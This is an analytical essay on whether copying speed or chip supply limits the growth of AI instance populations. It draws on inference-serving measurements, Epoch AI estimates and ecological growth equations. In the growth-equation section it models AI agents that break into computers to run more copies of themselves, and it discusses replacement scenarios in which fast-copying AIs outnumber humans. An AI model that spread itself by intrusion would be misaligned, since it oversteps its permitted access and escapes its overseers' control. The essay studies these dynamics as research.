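# Copying speed and computing hardware as limits on the growth of AI populations

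## Growth rates, AI instances and the hardware they run on

The growth rate of an AI population is the speed at which the number of running copies of a model rises. Estimates of that rate can differ by a factor of tens of thousands, depending on whether copying or hardware is assumed to be the limit. A trained AI model is a computer file that whoever holds it can copy in minutes, but each copy needs specialised chips to run, and the world's stock of those chips takes months to double. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, equivalent to doubling every seven and a half months.

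A new copy of an AI adds to the running population only if it has hardware to run on. Suppose that copying takes ten minutes and that each round duplicates every existing copy. The number of copies would double 144 times a day. Starting from one, it would pass 20 million in a little over four hours. That is roughly the number of AI chips that the five largest chip designers had shipped by late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. After a full day the number of copies would have 44 digits, and most of them would have no hardware to run on.

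The growth rate of an AI population could depend on the minutes it takes to copy an AI or the months it takes to add hardware. Working out which one sets the rate, and under what conditions, requires fairly strict definitions of what counts as a member of the population and how to measure the hardware.

### Models and instances

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a program that does arithmetic with them. During training, a large group of chips processes enormous quantities of text and other data and adjusts the weights until the model's output is good. Inference means using the finished model to produce output. It reads the weights without changing them, so any number of people can use the same weights at the same time, as long as there are enough chips to do the arithmetic.

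Models process and generate text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. To estimate how much work AI systems do, Epoch AI converts eight hours of human thought at 380 words a minute into about 240,000 tokens, which implies roughly four tokens for every three English words.

An instance is one running session of a model, working on its own task with its own context (the text it has received and produced so far). Someone asking a chatbot about a recipe and a programmer whose coding assistant is fixing a bug may be using identical weights at the same time, but they are using two instances. When the recipe session closes, the population falls by one and the weights are unaffected.

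Population here means the number of instances running at the same time. The ten-minute calculation goes wrong because copying a file of weights to a disk doesn't add a running instance. The population can also rise without more copying, since one set of weights, loaded into the memory of a group of chips, can serve many instances at once.

### Counting computation

The basic unit of computing work is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single piece of arithmetic such as one multiplication or one addition. Chip makers state a chip's speed in FLOP per second, written FLOP/s. This rate is easy to confuse with FLOP, which measures the amount of work.

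To generate a token, a model performs about two floating-point operations (FLOP) for each weight it uses. Epoch AI guesses that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, uses between 50 and 300 billion weights per token, which implies 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token. OpenAI has not published the model's size. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5×10^26 FLOP, roughly a quadrillion times the computation for one GPT-5 token. A developer trains each model once, but inference requires computation for every token that every instance processes.

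Chips differ greatly in speed, so the number of chips is a poor measure of hardware. Hardware is usually measured in H100-equivalents, which express any collection of chips as a number of Nvidia H100s, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates this by dividing the chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second (8-bit is a compact number format now common in inference) by the H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. For chips that cannot work in 8-bit formats, Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* uses their 16-bit performance instead.

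Measured hardware growth depends on whether it is counted in chips or in H100-equivalents. In Epoch AI's sales data, an Nvidia A100, a chip from 2020, counts as about 0.3 of an H100, and a B200, from 2024, as about 2.5. A data centre that replaced its A100s with the same number of B200s would have about eight times as many H100-equivalents with no increase in chips.

The H100-equivalent is based on chips' specification sheets. Epoch AI calls it an imperfect proxy, and its own work on GPT-5 assumes that chips running inference achieve only 5 to 30 per cent of their peak arithmetic speed. The measure also ignores memory, although instances with long contexts are usually limited by how fast a chip can move data in and out of memory. In November 2026 Epoch AI published a separate index for inference that includes memory and the links between chips. H100-equivalents are good for tracking the size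 of the world's hardware over time, but they are a much rougher guide to how many instances that hardware can run.

### Exponential growth and the ceiling

A quantity grows exponentially when its increase at each moment is proportional to its size at that moment. If N is the number of instances, then

dN/dt = rN, and so N(t) = N₀e^(rt)

where N₀ is the number at the start, t is time and r is the growth rate: the proportional increase per unit of time. The doubling time follows from setting e^(rt) equal to 2, which gives t = ln 2 / r, or about 0.693 divided by r.

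Growth figures for computing hardware usually come as a multiple per year, which can be converted to a doubling time in two steps. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. The natural logarithm of 2.6 is about 0.96, so the growth rate r is 0.96 a year. Dividing 0.693 by 0.96 gives a doubling time of a little under 0.73 of a year, or 8.7 months. Capacity grew by 160 per cent over the year, rather than 96 per cent, because what arrives in January is itself part of the base for growth in February.

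| Growth | r (per year) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 0.01 | 70 years |
| 2-fold a year | 0.69 | 12 months |
| 2.6-fold a year | 0.96 | 8.7 months |
| 3-fold a year | 1.10 | 7.6 months |
| 10-fold a year | 2.30 | 3.6 months |
| One doubling every ten minutes | about 36,400 | 10 minutes |

An r calculated this way applies only to the period it comes from. Epoch AI estimates that new computing capacity sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so a forecast that extended the 2023 rate would have been far too high within two years.

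The ceiling, K, is the largest number of AI instances that the available hardware can run at a given time. Ecologists call this limit carrying capacity. K rises whenever new chips come into service, unlike the carrying capacity of a pond, which stays roughly constant.

Because the population has a ceiling, its intrinsic growth rate can differ from its realised one. The intrinsic rate is the value of r when nothing is scarce, and the realised rate is what an observer would measure. Bacteria that divide every twenty minutes in fresh broth have a very high intrinsic rate, but a day later, in the same flask, their realised rate is about zero. For AI instances, the last row of the table is an intrinsic rate, assuming that copying takes ten minutes. It is nearly forty thousand times the rate at which computing capacity grew in Epoch AI's figure, and it could be the realised rate only while idle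 chips were available to run new instances.

### Where the question comes from

The growth rate r is of interest partly because of population models of replacement, in which two groups share an environment and grow at different rates, r₁ and r₂. The ratio of the first group to the second changes as e^((r₁ − r₂)t), so if the rates stay constant, the faster group eventually becomes nearly the whole population, however small it was at the start. The time this takes depends on the gap between the rates and only weakly on the starting numbers.

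When the model is applied to AI, its result depends almost entirely on the growth rate, r. An AI population that starts at one-millionth the size of a human population that is not growing would equal it in about fourteen and a half years at an r of 0.96 a year, or in about three hours and twenty minutes if it doubled every ten minutes. Neither figure is a forecast, and the number of instances does not measure what they can do. With results this far apart, the model is of little use until somebody has established what r is.

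The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a version of the replacement argument in his book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, selection favours whatever tends to reproduce more, so numbers are likely to rise until resources constrain them, and AI would bring that point forward because programs reproduce so much faster than humans. So even in this version, which starts from the speed of copying, resources set the limit on population. The argument applies only where newcomers draw their resources from a common pool, and offspring that had to live on what their parents gave them could escape the outcome.

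The economist Robin Hanson identified the hardware problem much earlier, in *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994). The paper considered "uploads", computer models of particular human brains that behave as the originals would. A copy of an upload can start work at once, without the childhood and schooling that slow human population growth. Hanson concluded that the upload population could grow as fast as factories could make new artificial brains and bodies, provided that someone paid for them, but he did not estimate how fast that would be. He also expected growth to depend on how quickly the copies could learn new jobs and the economy could absorb them, and he thought this growth would make wages fall steeply.

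Four years later, Hanson defended the point on a mailing list. The writer Damien Broderick had objected that everything depended on the technology, since an upload might need an expensive supercomputer, a good personal computer, or a device the size of a grain of sand. In *Re: overpopulation - more*, Hanson (1998) replied that once the physically possible growth rate is high enough, the outcome doesn't depend much on how high it is, and other things determine the actual rate. Broderick's variations would change the size of the hardware each upload needs, the size of the initial population, and perhaps the speed at which each upload runs.

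Hanson's reply defended a prediction about wages, but it also applies to growth rates. If each instance needs ten times as much hardware, the ceiling on the population is ten times lower, but it still doubles as often as the hardware does. The amount of hardware per instance affects the growth rate only when it changes over time. A population count also means little without the speed at which the instances run. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson's later book on emulated brains, the hardware cost of running an emulation is roughly proportional to its speed over a wide range, so a thousand emulations at human speed cost about as much to run as one at a thousand times human speed.

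Later writers kept both parts of the argument but gave them different weight. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, started from the premise that emulations, being software, "could be cheaply copied", and focused mainly on how related copies would behave towards one another. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, described exact reproduction as easy and fast "provided computer hardware is available". They expected the number of digital minds to grow exponentially or faster until other constraints took hold. They also thought hardware could be built rapidly, as long as the output of the minds running on it covered the cost of making it.

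A machine that earns more than it costs gives its owner a reason to buy another, but it does not make the factory produce chips any faster. AI chips depend on a long chain of suppliers, and a single company, TSMC in Taiwan, fabricates nearly all the advanced ones. Epoch AI's overview of the industry describes production as growing only as fast as the slowest link in that chain allows, and demand has exceeded production for years. Even so, the supply of chips can grow faster than the human population. Epoch AI's work on "digital workers" starts from the observation that the number of AI chips can double in a year, while the number of people cannot.

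The growth rate of an AI population should therefore depend on which resource is scarce. While some chips are idle, the speed of copying and starting instances limits growth, and a population could double within minutes, though not for long. Once the chips are full, the number of instances can rise only if someone adds hardware, runs more instances on each chip, or takes chips away from another use, and each of these happens at its own speed. The present situation looks closer to the second case. According to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026), demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

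## What it takes to copy a model and to run another instance

A stored model becomes a working instance in five steps. Someone sends the weights to the machine that will run them, and the machine loads them into the memory of its chips. A user or a program then opens a session, the model processes the input, and it generates the output one token at a time. Only the first two steps copy the weights. They can take less than a second or more than an hour, depending on the network and the software, but most new instances don't need them because some machine has already loaded the weights.

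### Moving the weights

File size and link speed set the shortest possible transfer time. A model with a trillion weights, stored at 4 bits each, takes up 500 gigabytes (GB), or 4 trillion bits. A link of 100 gigabits per second (Gb/s) can transfer the file in 40 seconds. At 10 Gb/s the transfer takes just under 7 minutes, and at 1 Gb/s it takes 67 minutes. At 16 bits per weight, a format common in training, each transfer would take four times as long.

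Inside a data centre, many links can carry parts of a model at once. Developers have worked hard to speed up these transfers for reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which the model attempts tasks and the trainer adjusts the weights according to the results. Separate chips often generate the attempts, and they need the new weights after every adjustment. *fabric-lib* (2025) describes software that sends a model with a trillion parameters (weights) from 256 training chips to 128 inference chips in 1.3 seconds. Each training chip writes its part of the model directly to the chips that need it. Older software, which organises all the chips into one communicating group, can take tens to hundreds of seconds. In *Miles v0.1* (2026), direct transfer cut the time to update Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, from 53 seconds to 7.

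At these speeds, the network is often not the bottleneck. The training system in *FlashNext-RL* (2026) sends 260 GB of weights to each receiving machine over a connection that could carry them in 0.7 seconds. Most of the time goes to gathering the weights from the training chips, converting them to the format the inference software expects, and loading them. In all these systems the inference software was already running, so the times don't include starting it.

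### Loading the weights and starting the server

A chip can run a large model quickly only if the weights are in its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory attached to the chip. A trillion weights at 4 bits take up 500 GB, far more than one chip can hold, so a server spreads a single copy over several chips. The largest models need more than one server. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, does not fit on a single server of B200 chips (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, *AgentX*, 2026).

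Loading time rises in proportion to the number of weights and the number of bits in each, according to measurements in *Breaking the Ice* (2026). But the time per bit depends heavily on the software. *FlashBoot* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) timed the loading of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion weights and an 805 GB file. The file started in the server's ordinary memory, so neither a disk nor a network could slow the loading. Two existing loaders took between 45 and 67 seconds. The connection to each chip could have moved that chip's share in 1.2 seconds, but the loaders moved the model as tens of thousands of separate pieces, and handling the pieces took nearly all the time.

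Zhu and colleagues then packed the weights into one continuous block and copied it directly from chip to chip within a rack. Filling eight groups of chips took about a third of a second. The groups formed a chain in which each passed the data on while still receiving it, so the number of copies barely affected the total time. If all eight had read from the same source, each would have received about an eighth of the source's bandwidth. These are a company's measurements of its own software on very new hardware, and most operators will be slower.

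The server program also has to start. *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) timed this for six small models, with 1 to 14 billion weights, using the popular open-source program vLLM. Starting took 57 to 85 seconds, and loading the weights took only 5 to 11 per cent of that time. For a model with 7 billion weights, the total was 74 seconds: 7 for loading the weights, 24 for compiling the model into code for the chip, 17 for initialising the software, 13 for working out how much memory would be left for users' contexts, and the rest for smaller jobs.

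Much of that work gives the same result on every server, so Kim and colleagues had the first server save its results for the others to read. They also prepared the remaining software in advance, and together these changes cut startup to between 11 and 21 seconds. They tested this on two servers and only emulated the shared memory it relies on. Loading would take a larger share of the time for a model a hundred times bigger. Still, an operator with ordinary software and an idle machine nearby can probably have another copy of a large model running within a few minutes. Ten minutes per copy, the assumption behind 144 doublings a day, is slow for machines in the same data centre and about right for two connected by a 10 Gb/s link.

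### How one copy serves many instances

Starting a session is much faster when the server already holds the weights. In *InstantInfer* (2026), the first token of a reply to a 1,000-token request arrived in 0.08 to 0.81 seconds when the model was already loaded. When the server had to load the model first, loading and start-up made up more than 99 per cent of the wait.

The model first processes the input, a stage called prefill. It handles all the input tokens in parallel and computes numbers for each, called keys and values, that it needs to generate later tokens. The server stores these in a KV cache so that the model doesn't have to process the whole context again for every new token. In the second stage, called decode, the model generates the output one token at a time. For each token, the chips read the weights and the instance's whole KV cache, then add an entry for the new token to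 the cache.

Instances can share weights, but each needs memory for its own context, which is stored in a KV cache. The cache for Kimi K2.6, a newer version of Kimi K2, takes about 35 kilobytes per token. An instance with 8,000 tokens of context therefore needs about 0.28 GB of HBM, and one with 128,000 tokens needs about 4.5 GB. Each instance also uses some of the chips' arithmetic capacity and memory bandwidth, the rate at which they can read data from HBM.

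Servers save memory bandwidth by batching, which means generating tokens for many instances at the same time. The chips have to move the weights from HBM into their arithmetic units for each decode step. In a batch of 500 instances, reading the weights once gives every instance its next token. As the batch grows, only the KV caches add to the data the chips must read.

### What limits prefill and decode

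In May 2026, Epoch AI built a mathematical model of this process to estimate how many tokens the world's newest chips could produce. Epoch assumed that every chip ran Kimi K2.6 at 4 bits per weight, in racks of 72 GB200 chips. Each rack has 13.4 terabytes (TB) of HBM, reads from it at 576 TB per second, and performs up to 720 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second.

The time for either stage is whichever is longer, the arithmetic or the movement of data, because the chips can do both at once:

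t = max(t_compute, t_data)

Compute limits prefill. Kimi K2.6 uses 32 billion of its weights for each token, which takes 64 billion floating-point operations. At the rack's peak speed, processing 8,000 input tokens takes about 0.7 milliseconds, and attention, the part of the calculation that relates each token to earlier ones, raises this to about 1 millisecond per user. Moving all the weights takes 0.9 milliseconds, but the rack does this once for the whole batch. With 100 users, the arithmetic takes about 100 milliseconds, while moving the weights still takes 0.9 milliseconds.

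Decode, by contrast, is limited by memory bandwidth. To give each user 1,000 output tokens, the rack has to read the weights 1,000 times. Each token uses only a small part of the model, but different tokens use different parts, so a large batch needs almost all of the weights at every step. The 1,000 reads take 868 milliseconds, and reading the KV caches adds about half a millisecond per user. The arithmetic takes at most half a millisecond per user. A batch of 100 users therefore needs 918 milliseconds for data movement and at most 50 for arithmetic. Larger batches make better use of the bandwidth. A batch of 800 produces eight times as many tokens in 1,268 milliseconds, only 38 per cent longer.

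Since the two stages leave different parts of the hardware idle, servers often run them together, using the spare arithmetic during decode to start on the next users' inputs. In Epoch AI's model, a rack that does this completes a batch of B users, each with 8,000 input and 1,000 output tokens, in

t = max(1.5B, 869 + 0.5B) milliseconds.

The two expressions are equal at about 870 users. Adding users increases the rack's total output up to that number, after which the arithmetic units are fully occupied and each additional user leaves fewer tokens for the others. With 25,000 input tokens, the number falls to about 130, because the arithmetic for attention grows with the square of the context length while the KV cache grows only in proportion to it.

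Real servers are slower than these formulas suggest. Epoch AI adjusted its model to fit 111 measured runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same design as K2.6, from InferenceX, a public benchmark by the research firm SemiAnalysis. In the best fit, chips reached 65 per cent of their stated arithmetic speed and 30 per cent of their stated bandwidth, and each step took an extra 5 milliseconds. This lowered the estimated output of a GB200 rack from 640,000 tokens a second to 400,000. Both figures include the speedup from speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens at a time for the large one to check.

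The adjustment matters less for busy systems. Without it, the model predicted speeds five times too high on average, but the error was smaller in the runs with the highest output. But even the largest Kimi runs used far less hardware than a full rack, so the rack estimate is partly an extrapolation.

### From tokens to instances

By the end of 2025, the industry had sold about 27,000 GB200 racks and 21,000 of the newer GB300 racks. Epoch AI estimates that together they could produce 20 billion output tokens a second for requests with 8,000 input tokens, but only 500 million for requests with 128,000. Epoch AI takes 35 tokens a second as the slowest speed users find acceptable. Dividing total output by 48,000 racks and then by 35 gives the number of sessions each rack can run at once.

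| Input tokens per request | Output of all racks (tokens/s) | Output per rack (tokens/s) | Sessions per rack at 35 tokens/s | KV cache per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | about 420,000 | about 12,000 | 0.28 GB |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 125,000 | about 3,600 | 0.9 GB |
| 128,000 | 500 million | about 10,000 | about 300 | 4.5 GB |

The hardware and the weights are the same in every row, but the number of instances varies by a factor of forty depending on the context length. Any estimate of how many instances this rack can run therefore has to specify the context length.

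Once a rack's arithmetic units are fully occupied, its total output hardly changes with the number of users, so doubling the speed of each session from 35 to 70 tokens a second would cut the number of short-context sessions it could serve from 12,000 to about 6,000. The lower speed is close to what commercial services offered when Epoch AI checked, with GPT-5.5 running at 30 to 35 tokens a second and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 50 to 60.

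Slowing each session down would let a server run more of them, but only until its memory ran out. At 240,000 tokens per eight-hour day, the rate that corresponds to human thought, each session needs 8.3 tokens a second. A GB200 rack's output would be enough for 48,000 such sessions, but their KV caches would take up about 13.4 TB, leaving no room for the weights. The server could move some contexts to slower memory, but there would be a delay whenever it needed them again.

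In the long-context case, the limit is arithmetic rather than memory. After loading the weights, a GB200 rack could hold about 2,900 contexts of 128,000 tokens, but it could serve only about 300 at 35 tokens a second. This is because Epoch AI treats each request as a single exchange, so the rack has to process 128,000 input tokens for every 1,000 tokens of output. A coding agent instead works over many turns, reading files, editing them, running tests and responding to the results, and the server can keep most of its context in the KV cache between turns. The figure of 300 is therefore probably too low for such agents, and estimating how many a rack could serve requires measurements of long sessions.

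### Counting coding agents

Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) presents a benchmark that measures how many coding agents a system can run at once. The company, which tests AI models and hardware, recorded agents fixing problems in public software projects and replays the sessions on different machines. The sessions last up to 200 turns, and inputs range from about 5,000 to 131,000 tokens, with a mean of 27,000. Most outputs are short, with a median of about 150 tokens according to the benchmark's results page, *AA-AgentPerf*.

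The benchmark simulates tool calls instead of running them. After each call, it waits for a time drawn from records of real calls, typically about a second, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*. While an agent waits, the server does no computation for it, but the agent's context still takes up memory unless the server moves or deletes it.

For the launch in June 2026, Artificial Analysis doubled the number of agents on a system until the system missed a performance target, then searched between the last two numbers for the exact maximum. The easiest target for DeepSeek V4 Pro required at least 20 tokens a second for 75 per cent of requests and a first token within 10 seconds for 95 per cent. The harder targets required 60 and 180 tokens a second, with shorter waits for the first token.

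Artificial Analysis found a large increase in agents per chip between the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, and the newer Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300. Full racks did better than single servers, and changes to the serving software moved the results significantly. NVIDIA, which makes these chips, gives the launch results for the easiest target as 57.5 agents per GB300 and 1.4 per H200. (Its table labels that target 30 tokens a second, although Artificial Analysis gives 20.)

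Chips may not account for the whole fortyfold difference. NVIDIA tuned the GB300 system, while Artificial Analysis set up the H200 system and warned that it might have more room for improvement. The GB300 result is equivalent to about 4,100 agents per rack, close to the 3,600 sessions with 25,000-token inputs in the table above. This supports the order of magnitude of Epoch AI's estimate but is not a close test of it, because the conditions differed. AgentPerf used a larger model, which lowers the count, but its lower speed target, pauses for tools and reusable context raise it.

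Artificial Analysis explains that the benchmark now plots a system's total throughput against the speed each agent receives, instead of reporting a maximum number of agents as its main result. A reader can still derive a number of agents from the curve, but only after choosing a speed.

Much depends on memory when sessions are longer. Quilici and colleagues replayed 393 recorded sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for SemiAnalysis. In their DeepSeek tests, half of the requests had more than 88,000 input tokens. A server with eight B300 chips ran 384 sessions at once, or 48 per chip, and had room in its high-bandwidth memory for about 43 million tokens of context. Of the context the server needed, 91 per cent was already in that memory. Epoch AI's long-context figure corresponds to only four sessions per chip, though the 384 sessions did not have to meet a fixed speed.

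A similar server with B200 chips had room for only 22 million tokens. When it ran 196 sessions, 73 per cent of the context was in HBM, and the server fetched nearly 20 per cent from ordinary memory. A B300 has only 50 per cent more HBM than a B200, but the weights take up the same space on both, so the B300 has roughly twice as much room left for contexts. The older H200 can run DeepSeek V4 for a few sessions, but it has too little HBM to compete when there are many, according to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX*.

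### When copying would be the limit

Copying takes almost no time for most new instances. Sending a trillion-parameter model to an empty rack at 10 Gb/s takes about 400 seconds. The rack can then serve 12,000 short-context sessions, so copying averages about a thirtieth of a second per instance.

Filling idle hardware, such as a newly opened data centre, can also be quick. If only one of the 48,000 racks holds a model at first, and every rack that has it copies it to an empty rack in each round, the number of copies doubles each round and all the racks have the model after 16 rounds. The transfers would take 11 minutes in total at 100 Gb/s, an hour and 47 minutes at 10 Gb/s, and about 18 hours at 1 Gb/s.

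These times assume that each rack that receives the model then sends it to others. If one machine had to send the model to every rack in turn, the transfers would take 22 days at 100 Gb/s, 222 days at 10 Gb/s (about as long as the world's stock of AI chips takes to double) and six years at 1 Gb/s. Slow links could hold back growth for months, but only if the model's owner also sent every copy from one machine.

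When many models share the same chips, copying speed can matter each time a model is loaded, even if the amount of hardware is fixed. Some cloud services load a model only when a customer sends a request and remove it when the requests stop. Kim and colleagues simulated 16 servers receiving 3.2 requests each second, and 15.6 per cent of the requests timed out. Starting models faster reduced that to 2.1 per cent without additional chips.

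## A growth equation with a copying limit and a hardware limit

If every machine that has a copy of a model keeps sending it to new machines, one at a time, the number of copies grows exponentially. A trillion-parameter model takes about 400 seconds to cross a 10 Gb/s link, so the number of copies can double every 400 seconds. Dividing ln 2 (0.693) by 400 seconds gives a growth rate r of about 55,000 a year. One copy becomes a million in 20 doublings, or 2.2 hours. If each copy of the weights serves the same number of instances, the number of instances also doubles every 400 seconds.

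Some transfers fail, and some instances stop. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, allow for both in a model of AI agents that break into computers to run more agents. For agents that act independently, their equation is

dN/dt = N(κq − μ)/τ

where τ is the average duration of an attempt to add agents, q is the probability that it succeeds, κ is the average number of agents that a success adds, and μ is the fraction of existing agents lost in the same time. The growth rate r is therefore (κq − μ)/τ. If half of all transfers fail and no instances stop, r halves to about 27,000 a year, which is still enormous.

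Crawley and Tanaka treat κ as a constant, which assumes that computing power never becomes scarce over the range they model. They note that κ would have to depend on N if computing power did become scarce. A population that can pass a million in an afternoon will soon run short of it.

### Filling idle hardware

The usual way to add a limit is the logistic equation, which Pierre-François Verhulst published in 1838:

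dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

The expression in brackets is the share of the ceiling K that is still free. When the hardware is nearly empty, the population grows at almost its full rate r. When the hardware is half full, the rate is r/2, and at the ceiling it is zero.

For a constant K, *Extreme events in population dynamics with functional carrying capacity* (2012) gives the solution:

N(t) = N₀Ke^(rt) / (K + N₀(e^(rt) − 1))

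In this example, K is 48,000, the number of GB200 and GB300 racks sold by the end of 2025, and one rack starts with a copy of the model. At 400 seconds per doubling, half the racks have the model after an hour and 44 minutes, and 99 per cent have it after about two and a half hours. Doubling at a constant rate would fill all of them in an hour and 47 minutes.

The biologist James Mallet describes a mechanism that produces this slowdown. In the "nest box" model of Mallet (2012), in *The struggle for existence*, there are T boxes, each with room for one female bird. Every bird produces offspring at a rate b and dies at a rate d. Each newborn flies to a box at random and survives only if the box is empty, which has a probability of 1 − N/T. The growth rate per bird is then

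(1/N) dN/dt = b(1 − N/T) − d

If machines sent the model to racks at random, the AI population's growth would slow as more transfers went to racks that already had it. A data centre has a scheduler, a program that assigns work to machines and keeps track of which ones are free. It could send the model only to free racks, wasting few transfers, so growth could stay exponential until almost the last rack.

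Some living populations also come close to this pattern. In *The shape of density dependence*, Fronhofer, Govaert and colleagues (2023) derived growth curves from how organisms consume food. If an organism can eat at nearly its maximum rate when food is fairly scarce, its population grows exponentially until it is close to the limit, then slows abruptly. They also fitted four equations to 42 growth curves of a single-celled organism that eats bacteria, and the logistic fitted best in only three. The logistic may therefore not match the exact shape of the slowdown, but for the 48,000 racks the shape affects only the last hour or so.

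### A ceiling that rises

Now suppose that the ceiling itself grows exponentially at a rate g, as companies install more chips:

K(t) = K₀e^(gt)

Let x be the occupied share of the ceiling, N/K. The proportional growth of a ratio is the growth of the numerator minus the growth of the denominator, so

(1/x) dx/dt = r(1 − x) − g

The occupied share stops changing when r(1 − x) equals g, at x = 1 − g/r. Below that value the right-hand side is positive and x rises; above it, x falls. As long as r is greater than g, the population therefore settles at

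N = K(1 − g/r)

Once x is constant, N is a fixed fraction of K and grows at the same rate, g. The intrinsic rate r determines only how close the population stays to its ceiling.

Mallet discusses the same expression for a logistic population from which hunters continually remove a fraction μ. The population settles at K(r − μ)/r instead of K. New hardware lowers the occupied share just as hunting lowers the population, because each empty rack dilutes the share and copying has to make up the difference.

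With r at 55,000 a year and g at 1.5, the empty share is 1.5/55,000, or 27 parts in a million. (A g of 1.5 means 4.5-fold growth a year, somewhat faster than Epoch AI's estimates for the stock of chips.) Of 48,000 racks, about 1.3 would be empty at any time. The population lags its ceiling by about 1/r, or a little under ten minutes. Copying ten times more slowly would extend this lag to about an hour and a half, and copying ten times faster would cut it to about a minute.

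| Time per doubling | r (per year) | Occupied share of the ceiling | Realised growth rate (per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 seconds | 550,000 | 99.9997% | 1.5 |
| 400 seconds | 55,000 | 99.997% | 1.5 |
| 67 minutes | 5,500 | 99.97% | 1.5 |
| 17 days | 15 | 90% | 1.5 |
| 84 days | 3 | 50% | 1.5 |
| 1 year | 0.69 | falls towards zero | 0.69 |

The first three rows differ a hundredfold in copying speed, but their populations differ by less than 0.03 per cent. Doubling g to 3 would have a far larger effect, making the population after a year 20 times its original size instead of 4.5 times. Copying would set the long-run growth rate only if the population took more than about five and a half months to double by copying, which is the hardware's doubling time when g is 1.5. The hardware would then grow faster than the copies could fill it, and N would grow at r.

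This result does not depend on the logistic equation. Under any rule in which growth per instance starts at r and falls steadily to zero as the hardware fills, the occupied share settles where growth per instance equals g. When g is less than a thirty-thousandth of r, that share is almost always very close to 100%. The exceptions are rules under which growth nearly stops while much of the hardware is still idle.

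The result that hardware is the limit depends on new copies making further copies. A single machine that sends the model to each rack in turn, at 400 seconds per rack, makes about 79,000 copies a year, however many copies already exist. At g = 1.5, a stock of 48,000 racks initially grows by 72,000 racks a year, so the machine could just keep up. Above about 53,000 racks, hardware would arrive faster than the machine could fill it, and copying would become the limit.

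Real hardware also arrives in batches, so the measured growth rate depends on the length of the measurement period. If 48,000 racks are full and a new data centre opens with another 1,000, a thousand of the full racks can each send one copy, and the new racks have the model 400 seconds later. The population has grown by about 2 per cent, equivalent to an r of roughly 1,600 a year, and then stops growing until the next delivery. Over a year of such deliveries, the actual growth rate is close to g, even though copying speed limits the rate during each burst.

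### What the ceiling consists of

The ceiling depends on three quantities. C is total inference capacity, φ is the share of it given to the population, and c is the capacity that one instance occupies. When that share is full,

N = φC/c

A GB200 rack that produces 420,000 tokens a second can run 12,000 sessions of a model at 35 tokens a second each. If its operator reserves half the rack for another model, φ is 0.5 and the rack can run 6,000 sessions of the first. C and c have to be in the same units and refer to the same model and context length.

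Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln N = ln φ + ln C − ln c

The rate of change of a quantity's logarithm is its proportional growth rate. Differentiating with respect to time therefore gives

growth rate of N = growth rate of φ + growth rate of C − growth rate of c

The three terms measure the growth that comes from a larger share, more hardware and less hardware per instance. Suppose that in one year capacity triples, the capacity per instance halves, and the share rises from 10 to 20 per cent. The population then grows by a factor of 3 × 2 × 2 = 12. In the equation, these changes contribute their natural logarithms, 1.10, 0.69 and 0.69, which add up to 2.48. The g in the moving-ceiling result is the sum of all three terms, so it can be well above the growth rate of the chip stock.

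The share can rise quickly, since an operator can switch a rack from one model to another in minutes, but it cannot exceed 1. A population that starts with 10 per cent of all capacity can therefore grow at most tenfold this way. Growth that continues for many years has to come from changes in C or c.

In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026), Derek Shiller of the research organisation Rethink Priorities used the same three quantities to forecast the number of "digital minds", AI systems with traits such as stable goals, a personality and general intelligence. One estimate starts from the projected capacity of AI chips, allots an assumed share of it to digital minds, and converts that share into a number of individuals. The other adds up the likely demand for each use, such as virtual friends, secretaries and characters in games. Together, the two estimates suggest hundreds of millions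 of digital minds by the early 2030s, with an uncertainty of several orders of magnitude.

Shiller expects demand to be the tighter limit, because the industry has supplied enough processors to meet demand for half a century. If that is right, N will stay below what the hardware could run, and neither copying nor chip production will set its growth rate. But this forecast covers the decades to 2050 and only AI systems that people treat as individuals. It could hold even if capacity for AI work in general is short, as Epoch AI described in May 2026.

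The population can also affect its own ceiling, if the output of its instances pays for more chips. The chips would still take time to arrive. *Punctuated evolution due to delayed carrying capacity* (2009) describes a logistic population whose ceiling depends on its own activity some time earlier. In a simple version for AI, the instances running today pay for a ceiling B times as high after a delay τ:

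K(t) = B·N(t − τ)

If copying is fast enough to keep the hardware full, the ceiling multiplies by B every period τ, and the growth rate g is ln B/τ. With B = 2 and a delay τ of six months, g is 1.4 a year. Cutting the delay to three months doubles g. Copying speed does not appear in the formula, so even a population that pays for all its own hardware grows only as fast as new hardware is built.

### Whether hardware belongs in r or K

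In the strict ecological sense, copying speed sets r and hardware sets K. Crombie (1945), writing about competition between grain insects, defined the rate in the logistic equation as the potential increase per head "under optimum conditions", and k as the largest population the medium can support. By that definition a shortage of chips cannot affect r, so the r of an AI population is about 55,000 a year whether or not anyone builds another data centre. The table conflicts with this definition because it implies that hardware sets the growth rate.

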